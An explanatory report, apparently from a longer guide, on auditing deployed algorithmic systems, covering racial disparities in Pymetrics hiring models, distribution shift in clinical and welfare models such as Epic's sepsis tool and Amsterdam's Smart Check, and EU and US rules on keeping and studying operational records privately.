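The two teams answered different questions. Wilson and colleagues checked whether the code applied the four-fifths rule to the bias group, but a model that passes that check can still fail the rule among actual applicants. Suppose a model favours fast players, and the Black and White members of the bias group are equally fast. If the Black applicants for one job are older than the White applicants and play more slowly, the model will recommend a smaller share of them, even though the code contains no error.

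The project page for the later study obscures this difference by citing the 2021 paper as earlier work that found little adverse impact because it looked at the vendor's data as a whole. Wilson and colleagues examined how Pymetrics built and tested its models, and did not merge real applications across positions.

The teams also looked at different models and cut-offs. The audit covered the company's standard procedure in one summer and excluded versions customised for particular employers, whereas the records cover four years. Pymetrics typically set its cut-offs at the 50th and 70th percentiles, while Bommasani and colleagues, on the company's advice, counted any score above 0.5 as a recommendation.

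Chance may explain some of the flagged positions. The significance test shows that two groups' rates probably differ, but not that the true ratio is below 0.8. If the model for a position recommends 135 of 300 Black applicants and 580 of 1,000 White applicants, the ratio is 0.78 and the difference is highly significant, so the position is flagged. But the true ratio could plausibly be between about 0.68 and 0.89. Some models among the 82 may therefore have met the company's standard in the long run.

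The yearly tests should have caught models that kept failing with real applicants. Pymetrics told the auditors that it retired such models, and it repeated in a white paper (pymetrics, 2023) that it frequently checked models in use. The later study doesn't show whether these checks worked, because its counts cover each position's whole history. To find out, an auditor would need the date and result of every check, and when the company replaced each failing model.

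Pymetrics hasn't publicly explained the disparities. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* that Pymetrics's current owner, Harver, did not respond to a request for comment. The data agreement entitled Pymetrics to have any remedial work documented in the researchers' publications, but the paper describes none.

### What the records leave out

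The records come from one vendor and end in 2022. Pymetrics screened people by how they played games, so the results may not apply to language models that read résumés.

The hiring records end with a recommendation, so Bommasani and colleagues don't know whom the employers interviewed or hired. Treating "not recommended" as a rejection is plausible for a position with thousands of applicants, but less safe for one with few. The researchers cite an experiment with fewer applications, in which recruiters shortlisted applicants from the bottom half of the ranking between 18% and 31% of the time.

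The records don't include data on job performance, so nobody can tell from them whether the models chose good workers, or whether a fairer model would have chosen equally good ones. An employer would need such data to defend a procedure that fails the four-fifths rule, so the finding could justify an investigation but doesn't prove that any employer broke the law. The rule also doesn't apply outside the United States, where many of the applicants lived.

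About 60% of applicants have no race in the records. Bommasani and colleagues expect the missing data to make their totals too low, since it removes affected people from the count and leaves some positions with too little data to test. But it could distort the ratios in either direction if applicants who stated their race differed from those who didn't. The 2020 auditors had reason to expect less missing data, because Pymetrics had told them that over 75% of players completed its demographic survey. Employers could stop the company from asking, which may explain part of the difference.

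The records also don't show what caused the disparities. Bana guesses that some behaviour in the games acts as a proxy for race. One game measures risk tolerance by having players pop balloons, and she points out that taking risks means something different to a person living in poverty. The disparities could also arise because the models learn from each employer's current staff, who may not be very diverse. The researchers couldn't investigate either explanation with the data they had.

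### New York's attempt to require records

Auditors face the same choice between test groups and real applicants under New York City's Local Law 144, which also requires employers to post their yearly bias audits. The city's rules allow test data only when historical data is too scarce, and the Pymetrics case supports this preference for historical data.

But the city's guidance may undo much of the benefit. In its worked example, a vendor collects data from several employers, and Bommasani and colleagues interpret the calculation as pooling all of it across positions and employers. An audit that pooled the Pymetrics records this way would report a ratio of 0.90 for Black applicants and reveal none of the 82 failing positions.

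BABL AI has audited Pymetrics under New York City's Local Law 144. Its *Bias Audit for New York City Local Law 144* (2023) describes the auditor's task as giving an opinion on the company's assertions about its bias testing, and notes that such audits have no generally accepted standards. That task is closer to what Wilson and colleagues did than to a new study of what happened to applicants for each position.

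In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found posted audit reports for only 18. The other 373 didn't necessarily break the law. Employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, so an outsider can't tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the law. This discretion also makes the posted audits an unreliable sample, because an employer with a poor result has a reason to decide that the law doesn't apply.

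The city has not done much better at finding violations. The New York State Comptroller examined its enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective" in a December 2025 report, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the city had found one, as RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports. The city had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to the Comptroller's announcement, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted.

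The city agency has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Stricter enforcement should make more audits public, but auditors will report each position separately only if the guidance changes or they choose to.

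## Case reports of systems that met a different population

A model that passes its tests on one group of people can fail on another, as some Pymetrics models did when real applicants replaced the bias group. Distribution shift is a common reason. In *D-Hacking*, Black, Gillis and Hall (2024) point out that organisations often train a model in one region and use it in another, or keep it for years without retraining.

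### Three kinds of change at one hospital

An emergency department might use a model that estimates each patient's chance of having bacterial pneumonia from age, temperature, cough and blood oxygen. Here, *X* stands for these inputs and *Y* for the true diagnosis.

| Form of shift | What happens at the hospital | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| *Covariate shift* | A care home opens nearby, so more patients are over 80 | P(X), the mix of inputs |
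| *Label shift* | Pneumonia becomes more common in winter, with the same symptoms as before | P(Y), the share of patients who have it |
| *Concept drift* | A new virus starts to cause the same cough and fever | P(Y\|X), the chance that a patient with given signs has bacterial pneumonia |

Covariate shift does no harm if the model's estimates are right for every kind of patient. But if the model was trained on only a few patients over 80, its estimates for them may be wrong, and it is now used on more of them.

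Label shift makes the estimates wrong by an amount that the hospital can calculate. Suppose pneumonia goes from 10% to 20% of patients, while patients with and without it look the same as before. Every patient's odds then rise by the same factor:

(0.20/0.80) / (0.10/0.90) = 2.25

If the model gives a patient a 30% chance, the odds are 0.43. Multiplying those odds by 2.25 gives 0.96, or a 49% chance. The model still ranks patients in the right order, so applying the same correction to every score is enough.

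That kind of correction doesn't work for concept drift, because the ranking itself can be wrong. For example, the virus may make fever a less reliable sign of bacterial pneumonia without changing how reliable low blood oxygen is. The hospital needs new cases with confirmed diagnoses to find out whether this has happened.

### Spotting different patients in the records

Covariate shift is the easiest of these to find, because the operational record already contains the inputs. The auditor divides an input into categories and compares each category's share at the time of the audit, *eᵢ*, with its share now, *aᵢ*. The *population stability index* (PSI), which lenders have long used to monitor credit scores, adds up the differences:

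PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) × ln(aᵢ/eᵢ)

| Age | Share at the audit | Share now | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 50% | 40% | −0.10 × ln(0.80) = 0.022 |
| 50 to 74 | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| 75 and over | 20% | 30% | 0.10 × ln(1.50) = 0.041 |

The total is about 0.06. A category adds to the index whether its share rises or falls, so gains and losses can't cancel out. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 is a minor shift and a value above 0.25 is a major one.

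That rule ignores the number of patients. With 100 patients in each period, chance alone would produce a PSI of 0.06 or more about one time in five, but with 1,000 in each it almost never would. A two-sample test, like those for detecting system changes, accounts for this. The index also covers only one input at a time. If the hospital starts to see more old patients with fever and fewer young patients with fever, the shares for age and for fever can each stay the same, and the index would then miss the change.

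*A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes an alarm of this kind at Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health provider. Clalit uses a model to predict which chronic patients are likely to be hospitalized, so that nurses can contact them first. In mid-2023, its monitoring detected a shift in one input, the latest blood level of the enzyme lactate dehydrogenase. Clalit then simulated the effect on its predictions by running the model at three-month intervals from June 2023 to September 2024, with and without a correction for the shifted values.

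The second step matters because an alarm shows that the data have changed but not why. Blood test results can rise because patients are sicker or because the laboratory has new equipment. If the equipment is the cause, the hospital should correct the data rather than change the model.

In a national sample of US hospitals, only 58.1% monitored their AI tools after introducing them in 2024, and most of those didn't check continuously for drift, according to *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*.

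### Outcomes that arrive late or never

Input monitoring can't detect pure concept drift. If the new virus replaces an old one and brings in patients of the same ages with the same coughs and fevers, the PSI is zero for every input. No other statistic calculated from the inputs would detect the new virus either, because only the relationship between inputs and diagnoses has changed.

*Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* gives a similar example. A model that learned to predict COVID-19 deaths before vaccines were available would dangerously overestimate the risk once most patients had been vaccinated. A hospital could discover the error by comparing predictions with actual deaths, but not from the scans alone.

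Outcomes often arrive too late to be much help. A model that predicts death within 30 days makes at least a month of predictions before anyone can check the first, and a lender may wait years to learn who repays. Vadlamani and colleagues therefore want auditors to keep estimating the risk that a system is breaking its limits, and to state the uncertainty, instead of waiting for complete results. *TRIAGE*, a proposed framework for evaluating clinical AI, recommends watching substitutes for outcomes, such as the spread of predicted risks and the model's confidence, and rechecking the model periodically on new patients. These substitutes can't detect concept drift either, because the model calculates its risks and confidence from the inputs, so the rechecks are essential.

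Other outcomes are never recorded. If the emergency department orders X-rays only for patients with high scores, it seldom learns which low-scoring patients had pneumonia, so its records can look good while the model misses more and more cases. The system can also change the outcome it predicts. When a Clalit nurse's visit keeps a high-risk patient out of hospital, a correct warning looks like a false alarm in the records.

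An organisation can recover some of the missing outcomes by checking a random sample of the cases its system cleared. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests having radiologists do this with X-rays that an AI has called normal. In the pneumonia example, the hospital might clear 2,000 patients a month and X-ray a random 100 of them anyway. If three turn out to have pneumonia, the best estimate is 60 missed cases a month, but the true number could plausibly be from about 12 to 170. The hospital would have to combine several months of samples to detect a change in the number of missed cases, unless the change was large.

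### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In 2019, Amsterdam began designing a model called Smart Check to select welfare applications for investigation. Investigators can demand bank records or visit an applicant's home, and more than half of their investigations of applications found no wrongdoing. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of cases. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw followed the project, and the Pulitzer Center published their account in *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

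The model learned from 3,400 past investigations and used 15 characteristics, such as assets and earlier benefits. The city left out gender, nationality and age. The city then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and staff re-examined the ones the model flagged, with no consequences for the applicants.

Lighthouse Reports published a breakdown of the original model's results. The city had calculated the breakdown for Lighthouse because privacy law prevented the release of individual records.

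| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants in the group | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who did not need investigating | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by the first three measures and Dutch applicants worse by the last. The city chose to measure wrong flags as a share of all applicants because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. By that measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged.

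The city tried to correct this by *reweighting* the training data. Among past cases that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to applicants with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one, and it did the opposite among cases that had not deserved investigation. On the test data, most of the nationality gap disappeared, but the gap between men and women remained. The city then used the model on nearly 1,600 live applications in 2023.

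| Stage | More often wrongly flagged, by nationality | More often wrongly flagged, by gender |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| Original model | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted model, test data | About equal | Men |
| Reweighted model, live pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

The pilot also failed at its main purpose. The model sent more people for investigation, and those investigations were hardly more likely to find a problem than the ones caseworkers had ordered.

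Label shift can explain the extra investigations. More than half of the training cases were labeled "investigation-worthy", while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the beneficiary population. Smart Check flagged every application with a score above 0.56. If 50% of training cases and 7% of live applications truly deserved investigation, the odds calculation used for pneumonia gives an application scoring 0.56 only about a 9% chance of deserving it. This estimate is rough because the 7% measures how many cases caseworkers flagged, which may differ from how many deserved investigation. Lighthouse Reports also concludes that the threshold was too low and that the city could easily have raised it.

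The reversed bias is harder to explain. The live applicants may have differed from the earlier ones, or the reweighting may have overfitted the test data. The city also admitted that its staff's judgements of what deserved investigation were partly subjective, so a change in those judgements would change the measured bias.

The difference could also be due to chance. If 800 men and 800 women had applied and the model had wrongly flagged 15% of the men, a rate 22% higher for women would be 18.3%, a difference of about 1.8 standard errors, which is just short of the usual standard for significance. The pilot gave the city good reason to doubt that the model was fair, but it was too small to establish a lasting bias against women.

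Laboratory results show that a correction for bias can fail when the population changes. Black and colleagues trained models to keep the gap in selection rates between groups small, then tested them on a shifted population. With mortgage data from two areas of Boston, one model's gap grew from 8.69 to 30.63 percentage points while its accuracy rose from 82% to 92%. The gap grew for all eight models they tested on mortgage and income data. Anyone who monitored only accuracy would have thought the Boston models were improving.

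Rutger Groot Wassink, who oversaw social affairs for Amsterdam, told the council in late November 2023 that he was stopping the pilot. (Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* gives the date as autumn 2024, but the more detailed accounts agree on 2023.) The project's manager had wanted about another year to test and refine the model, but couldn't say for certain that it did not discriminate. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for a consultant.

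Applications went back to the caseworkers, whom the city's analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. *Researchworthiness*, the city's public Algorithm Register entry on Smart Check, now lists the model as out of use. It still states that the model treats groups more equally than staff do and is better at choosing cases, but those claims rest on tests from before the pilot.

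### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. In 2018, the US health-records company Epic Systems released a model to warn hospitals of it early, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. In 2021, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan measured an AUC of 0.63 on almost 40,000 stays at their own hospital, according to the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model raised an alert for 18% of hospitalised patients but missed two thirds of those with sepsis.

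Different patients account for only part of the gap between these figures, because Epic and the Michigan team also measured different things. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one federal agencies use, and excluded scores from after a clinician had acted. Singh considered Epic's definition imprecise and not clinically meaningful, though he did not think its analysis was wrong.

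Epic replied that the researchers had picked a low alert threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to catch more possible cases, and had skipped the tuning that a hospital does before using the model. In *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Jercich also quotes Epic's argument that the model would probably have caught 183 patients whom clinicians might have missed. The objection about the threshold is fair for the number of alerts, but it can't explain the low AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold.

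Other hospitals got very different results from the same model. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs in outside evaluations from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes worse performance at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions.

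*Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (University of Michigan, 2024) describes a further study, of 77,000 adults. The model scored 87% when the researchers counted predictions from the whole hospital stay, but did no better than chance when they used only data from before patients received treatment or tests. Much of its apparent skill came from signs that doctors already suspected sepsis. An auditor can discover this only if the operational record includes the time of each score, test and treatment.

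Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It adopted the international consensus definition of sepsis, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, and let hospitals tune the model on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared both versions on the same 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. The new version triggered the alerts while the old one ran silently.

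| Result across the four systems | Original version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The share of flagged patients who had sepsis is calculated at thresholds that catch 60% of cases. The original version's results are good evidence that the population matters, because its AUC varied by almost 0.2 between health systems even though its formula is fixed and the researchers used the same definition of sepsis everywhere.

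The second version is clearly better, but it still needs local checks. The score at which it caught 60% of cases was 14 at one health system and 37 at another. Staff would also have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who develops sepsis within 12 hours. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the original version.

Even these results may slightly overstate the model's performance. The definition counts a patient as having sepsis only if doctors ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert may prompt doctors to order them, which would make the prediction count as correct. Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates had not risen after the new version came into use, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely.

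### Testing for shift in advance

An auditor doesn't have to wait for the population to change. Bhanot, Baldini and colleagues, in *Stress-testing Fairness Mitigation Techniques under Distribution Shift using Synthetic Data*, create artificial populations from existing records, a method they extended in 2023 into a tool called the Fairness Auditor. The population is built like this:

1. Count the records in each combination of group and outcome.
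2. Choose new totals, for example half the patients older and 20% ill.
3. Scale the counts to fit the new group totals, then to fit the new outcome totals, and repeat until they fit both. This is *iterative proportional fitting*.
4. Draw records at random from each combination, with repeats allowed, until the numbers match.

In an invented example, a model finds 80% of the ill patients among both younger and older people. It wrongly flags 10% of the healthy younger patients and 20% of the healthy older ones.

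| | Original population | Altered population |
|---|---|---|
| Younger, ill | 35 | 55 |
| Younger, healthy | 665 | 445 |
| Older, ill | 45 | 145 |
| Older, healthy | 255 | 355 |
| Accuracy | 87% | 84% |
| Younger patients flagged | 13.5% | 17.7% |
| Older patients flagged | 29.0% | 37.4% |

The model hasn't changed, but it is less accurate in the altered population, and the gap between the age groups' flag rates has grown from 15.5 to 19.7 points.

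*Equalized odds* compares groups by how often the model flags ill people and how often it flags healthy people. Those rates stay at 80%, 10% and 20% in every scenario because the method changes only how many records come from each combination. An auditor who tested a finished model on equalized odds alone would get the same result in every scenario, apart from chance variation.

Bhanot and colleagues did use equalized odds, but they trained a new model in every scenario. They were testing whether reweighting, the kind of correction Amsterdam used, works in different populations. Using intensive care records, they varied the share of White patients and the share of patients who died from 10% to 90%, in steps of 10 points. Reweighting kept the gap between Black and White patients below 0.1 in most scenarios, but not, for example, when 30% of patients died and most patients were White. On income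 data, the gap between men and women stayed at 0.1 or more in almost every scenario, and reweighting sometimes widened it. The later Fairness Auditor also lets the training and test populations shift separately, which is closer to what happens to a system in use.

These scenarios can't represent the new virus or a changed blood test, because the method assumes that ill older patients, for instance, will look like the ill older patients already in the records. They also can't include a kind of patient who was never in the records. The 145 ill older patients in the example are copies of 45 real ones, so the results for them are no more certain than before. If the auditor splits the data into training and test sets after copying, the same patient can end up in both, which makes a model look better than it is.

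### Which shifts call for action

The size of a shift doesn't reliably indicate how much harm it does. In the PSI example, suppose the model is right for 95% of patients under 50, 90% of those aged 50 to 74 and 70% of those aged 75 and over. When the age mix changes, the model's overall accuracy falls from 88.5% to 86%, even though the shift's PSI of 0.06 counts as minor. If the model were right for 90% of patients at every age, a much larger shift in age mix would leave its accuracy unchanged.

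A shift is harmful if the system no longer meets its standards for accuracy and fairness, either overall or for any group large enough to measure. Results always vary somewhat, so deployers should set these standards in advance to avoid retraining the system after every dip. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* describes a COVID-19 model whose AUC was about 0.70 over 19 weeks of use but ranged from 0.66 to 0.74 during that time.

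| What the auditor finds | What the deployer should do |
|---|---|
| Inputs have shifted, but accuracy and error rates still meet the standard for every group | Record the shift and keep using the system |
| Inputs have shifted, and outcomes are not yet available | Check a random sample by hand, with extra cases from the groups that have grown |
| A measurement or data feed has changed | Correct the data, then rerun the affected cases |
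| The outcome has become more or less common, but the ranking is still good | Correct the scores or move the threshold |
| The model does badly on a kind of person who used to be rare | Send those cases to people until there is enough data to retrain |
| The same inputs now lead to different outcomes | Stop relying on the affected scores, and retrain on recent outcomes |
| Errors fall more heavily on one group, and the cause is unknown | Suspend the system where errors do serious harm, and check whether the alternative is any fairer |

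Retraining a model or moving its threshold changes the system, so the auditor has to repeat the earlier tests. Amsterdam's reweighted model had passed its fairness check on old applications, but the city found a new bias only when it checked again on live ones.

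## Keeping and studying operational records under privacy limits

The journalists who investigated Smart Check couldn't replay a single application because privacy law kept Amsterdam from releasing individual records. Many audits of operational records run into the same conflict, because auditors want detailed records that go back years and the people described in them have good reasons to want them deleted.

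### What a record has to contain

Suppose the bank declines Emily Walsh's car loan in September, and she complains the following March. The log entry reads "declined, score 68". That isn't enough to reconstruct the decision, because the bank may have raised its threshold in August, or a loan officer may have overruled the system.

| Item | What the auditor needs it for | Does it identify anyone? |
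|---|---|---|
| Input, as the system received it | Replaying the case | Yes, often even without a name |
| Output, including the score | Seeing how close the decision was | When linked to her file |
| Version of the model and other software | Telling a system change from a distribution shift | No |
| Settings: instructions, filters, threshold | Finding which part of the system caused the result | No |
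| Time of each step | Checking whether the score came before or after a person acted | Sometimes, in combination with other items |
| Human action, with the reason | Separating the system's errors from the staff's | Yes, the employee |
| Outcome, such as repayment | Measuring accuracy | When linked to her file |
| Group membership | Measuring a gap | Yes in combination, and often sensitive |

Records of human oversight are easy to neglect. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that companies often present an organisational chart as proof of oversight, when they should be able to show a named reviewer with the authority to decide and a record of what happens when the system behaves abnormally. Many companies also have a retention policy but can't prove that it covers the AI system in question or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs.

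Removing Emily's name doesn't make her record anonymous, because she may be the only nurse in town with her income, employer and postcode. Replacing her name with a code and storing the key separately is called *pseudonymisation*. It reduces the damage from a leak, but whoever has the key can still identify her.

The bank can, however, keep different items for different lengths of time. Versions and settings don't identify anyone, so the bank can store them indefinitely. It might delete applications after a year and keep only counts of approvals by month and group. An auditor could still measure an old gap in approvals between groups, but could no longer replay the cases to find its cause.

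### What EU law will require, and when

The EU's AI Act places logging duties on high-risk systems, which include many of those used in hiring, credit and welfare. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the inputs that led to a match and the people who verified the results. For hiring or lending systems, the article specifies the purposes of the logs but not their contents, so a log could comply and still lack something an auditor needs.

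Article 19 of the EU AI Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers. It also requires them to monitor the system and to tell people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them. Both articles allow other laws, particularly data-protection law, to change the retention period.

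Six months is a short time to keep records for an audit. If an auditor comes once a year, the records of half the year's decisions may already be gone, and a lender may not know for several years who repaid. The phrase about the system's purpose could justify keeping records longer, but the deployer would have to argue for it.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. According to the law firm Cobalt, the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026.

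One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and are still working on the rest. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) thinks that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendment mostly bought time instead of fixing the problem.

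The rules will cover a hiring tool already on the market before December 2027 only once its design changes significantly. A private employer could therefore use an old tool for years without any logging duty under the Act. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), by contrast, has applied since 2018. Under its principle of *data minimisation*, an organisation may process only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose, and under *storage limitation* it may keep them in identifiable form only as long as that purpose requires. In December 2026, EU law therefore already limits how much a bank may keep about Emily, while the AI Act doesn't yet oblige the bank to log anything about her. Keeping data in case an auditor wants them one day is a weak purpose under the GDPR, so the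 bank has a much stronger justification if it writes down which tests it will run, on which fields and how often.

### Sensitive data for finding bias

The GDPR gives extra protection to *special categories* of data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age aren't among them, so a deployer can usually measure a gap between men and women under the ordinary rules, but it needs a specific legal ground to measure one between ethnic groups.

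Article 10(5) of the AI Act originally supplied one, but only for providers of high-risk systems. The Omnibus deleted that paragraph and put a new Article 4a in its place, which also covers deployers, and providers of other AI systems. The legislators' reasoning is that a deployer's own actions can introduce bias, and that tools outside the high-risk category can also shut people out of public services. Article 4a is already in force. It permits the processing only where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, and only if all of these conditions hold:

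- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job
- technical limits prevent re-use, and the organisation applies up-to-date security, including pseudonymisation
- only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents that access
- no other party receives or accesses the data
- the organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first
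- its records explain why the processing was necessary

Under the condition about synthetic data, a deployer that wants to use records instead of probes has to explain why invented applicants wouldn't be enough. It often can, because matched pairs can't show how real applicants from each group fare.

Read literally, the ban on access by other parties stops a bank from sending applicants' ethnicity to an outside audit firm, so the bank may have to do the calculation itself and pass on only the totals. Because of the deletion rule, a second auditor can't check the first one's work on the same data. For most of the organisations it newly covers, Article 4a is also only a permission, and it says explicitly that it doesn't oblige them to look for bias.

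### The ChatGPT logs

A copyright case in New York shows how preserving records can conflict with privacy. The New York Times and other publishers are suing OpenAI, and they wanted ChatGPT's logs as evidence of how often it reproduced their articles. In May 2025 the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs that it would otherwise delete. The order covered conversations that users had deleted, which OpenAI normally erases within 30 days. It didn't affect ChatGPT Enterprise or customers whose contracts rule out any retention.

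OpenAI objected that the order to keep logs broke its promises to users who had nothing to do with the case. The publishers were concerned that evidence was disappearing every day. Both were right, and a later order could not have recovered deleted logs. OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended in late September 2025, but it still had to keep those it had already saved.

The parties then argued over who could see the logs. In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million conversations after removing identifying details. OpenAI wanted to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations related to the publishers' work. District judge Sidney Stein upheld Wang's order in January 2026.

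OpenAI's proposal to select conversations by search terms would have exposed far fewer people, but hand-picked conversations can't show how common something is. If ChatGPT reproduced an article in one conversation out of 100,000, a random sample of 20 million should contain about 200 examples. The court's solution still left a risk, because a person can be recognisable from a story they told the chatbot even after software has removed every name.

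The preservation order was so broad because nobody had set aside a sample beforehand. A deployer that stores a random 1% of its decisions under strict access rules, and deletes the rest on schedule, can answer many later questions about how often something happened without keeping everyone's data.

### When nobody recorded the group

A complete log of inputs and decisions can't reveal a racial disparity if it doesn't record race. About 60% of the applicants in the Pymetrics records had no race listed.

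The simplest remedy is to ask people, explain why, and keep their answers away from whoever makes the decision. Their answers are usually more accurate than any guess, but refusals to answer can still distort the measured gap, and a larger sample won't correct that.

The second method is to infer race from names and addresses. *Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding* starts with the share of people with a given surname who belong to each group, then adjusts it for where the person lives:

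P(group | surname, area) ∝ P(group | surname) × P(area | group)

Suppose 60% of people with the applicant's surname are Black and 40% are White. The applicant's area is home to 1 in 10,000 of the country's Black residents and 4 in 10,000 of its White residents. Multiplying the surname and area figures for each group gives a ratio of 0.6 × 1 to 0.4 × 4, or 0.6 to 1.6, so the chance that the applicant is Black is 0.6/2.2, or 27%.

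Lenders generally may not ask car-loan applicants about race, so the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used this method to infer it when investigating the lender Ally. In 2013 Ally agreed to pay $98 million over higher interest charges to minority borrowers. In a 2014 study for a lenders' trade association, the economists Baines and Courchane tested the method on mortgages where the borrower's race was known. When they counted borrowers as African American only if the estimated probability was at least 80%, they found fewer than a quarter of the actual African American borrowers. This shows how many borrowers a cut-off can miss, but it isn't the error rate in the Ally case, because the Bureau used the probabilities themselves instead of a cut-off.

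Mistakes in the labels also distort the gap. Suppose a bank approves 40% of Black applicants and 60% of White applicants. A quarter of the people the method labels Black are White, and a tenth of those it labels White are Black. If the mistakes are unrelated to the decisions, the measured approval rates are 45% and 58%, so the gap appears to be 13 points instead of 20. Mistakes can also make the gap look larger than it is. If the bank gives applicants from poor areas lower scores, and the method tends to label people from those areas Black, it may attribute some of the effect of address to race.

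The third method computes on data that nobody sees in full. *Secret sharing* splits each person's answer into two random-looking numbers, each held by a separate organisation. For example, the answers of three people whom the bank approved could be coded as 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, with numbers wrapping around to 0 at 100.

| Applicant | Answer | Share held by A | Share held by B |
|---|---|---|---|
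| First | 1 | 73 | 28 |
| Second | 0 | 15 | 85 |
| Third | 1 | 40 | 61 |
| Total, wrapped at 100 | 2 | 28 | 74 |

Neither organisation can learn anything about any one applicant from its own column. Each publishes only its total. The totals, 28 and 74, add up to 102, which wraps around to 2, so the bank has approved two women. Researchers at Boston University built a similar system, which employers in the Boston area have used to pool payroll data and measure pay gaps.

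Secret sharing protects the answers during the calculation unless the two organisations collude, but it doesn't make the answers accurate or complete. It also doesn't protect the result. If only one woman applied and the published total is 1, the total reveals the decision in her case. Article 4a doesn't specify whether giving another organisation a share counts as giving it the data.

### Clio: summaries instead of conversations

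A chatbot's logs contain a vast amount of private text, and the auditor may not know what to look for. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that Anthropic built so its staff could study how people use Claude without reading their conversations.

1. **Extract features.** A model reads each conversation and notes its topic, language and other attributes, under instructions to leave out private details.
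2. **Cluster.** Software turns each topic summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups summaries with similar numbers.
3. **Remove small groups.** Clio drops a cluster unless it contains enough conversations from enough different accounts.
4. **Summarise.** A model writes a title and description for each remaining cluster, again without private details.
5. **Remove identifying groups.** Another model checks the descriptions and deletes any cluster that still reveals something private.
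6. **Arrange.** Clio sorts the clusters into a hierarchy that staff can browse.

Processing 100,000 conversations cost an estimated $49.

To test Clio's accuracy, the researchers generated 19,476 artificial conversations on 20 known topics. Clio put 94% in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing, and its accuracy stayed above 92% in all 15 languages. On artificial conversations about harmful subjects, accuracy was 84%, partly because the model tended to avoid writing or describing such material. Staff also compared 200 real conversations with their summaries and judged 96% accurate. The most common error was leaving out some of the topics covered in a long conversation.

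The privacy test used a five-point scale. A request for a jingle that names the user's small startup scores 2, which counts as private, while a detail that fits a few thousand people scores 3, which is acceptable. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, private information appeared in about 10% of the original conversations, 1.5% of the individual summaries, and none of the cluster descriptions.

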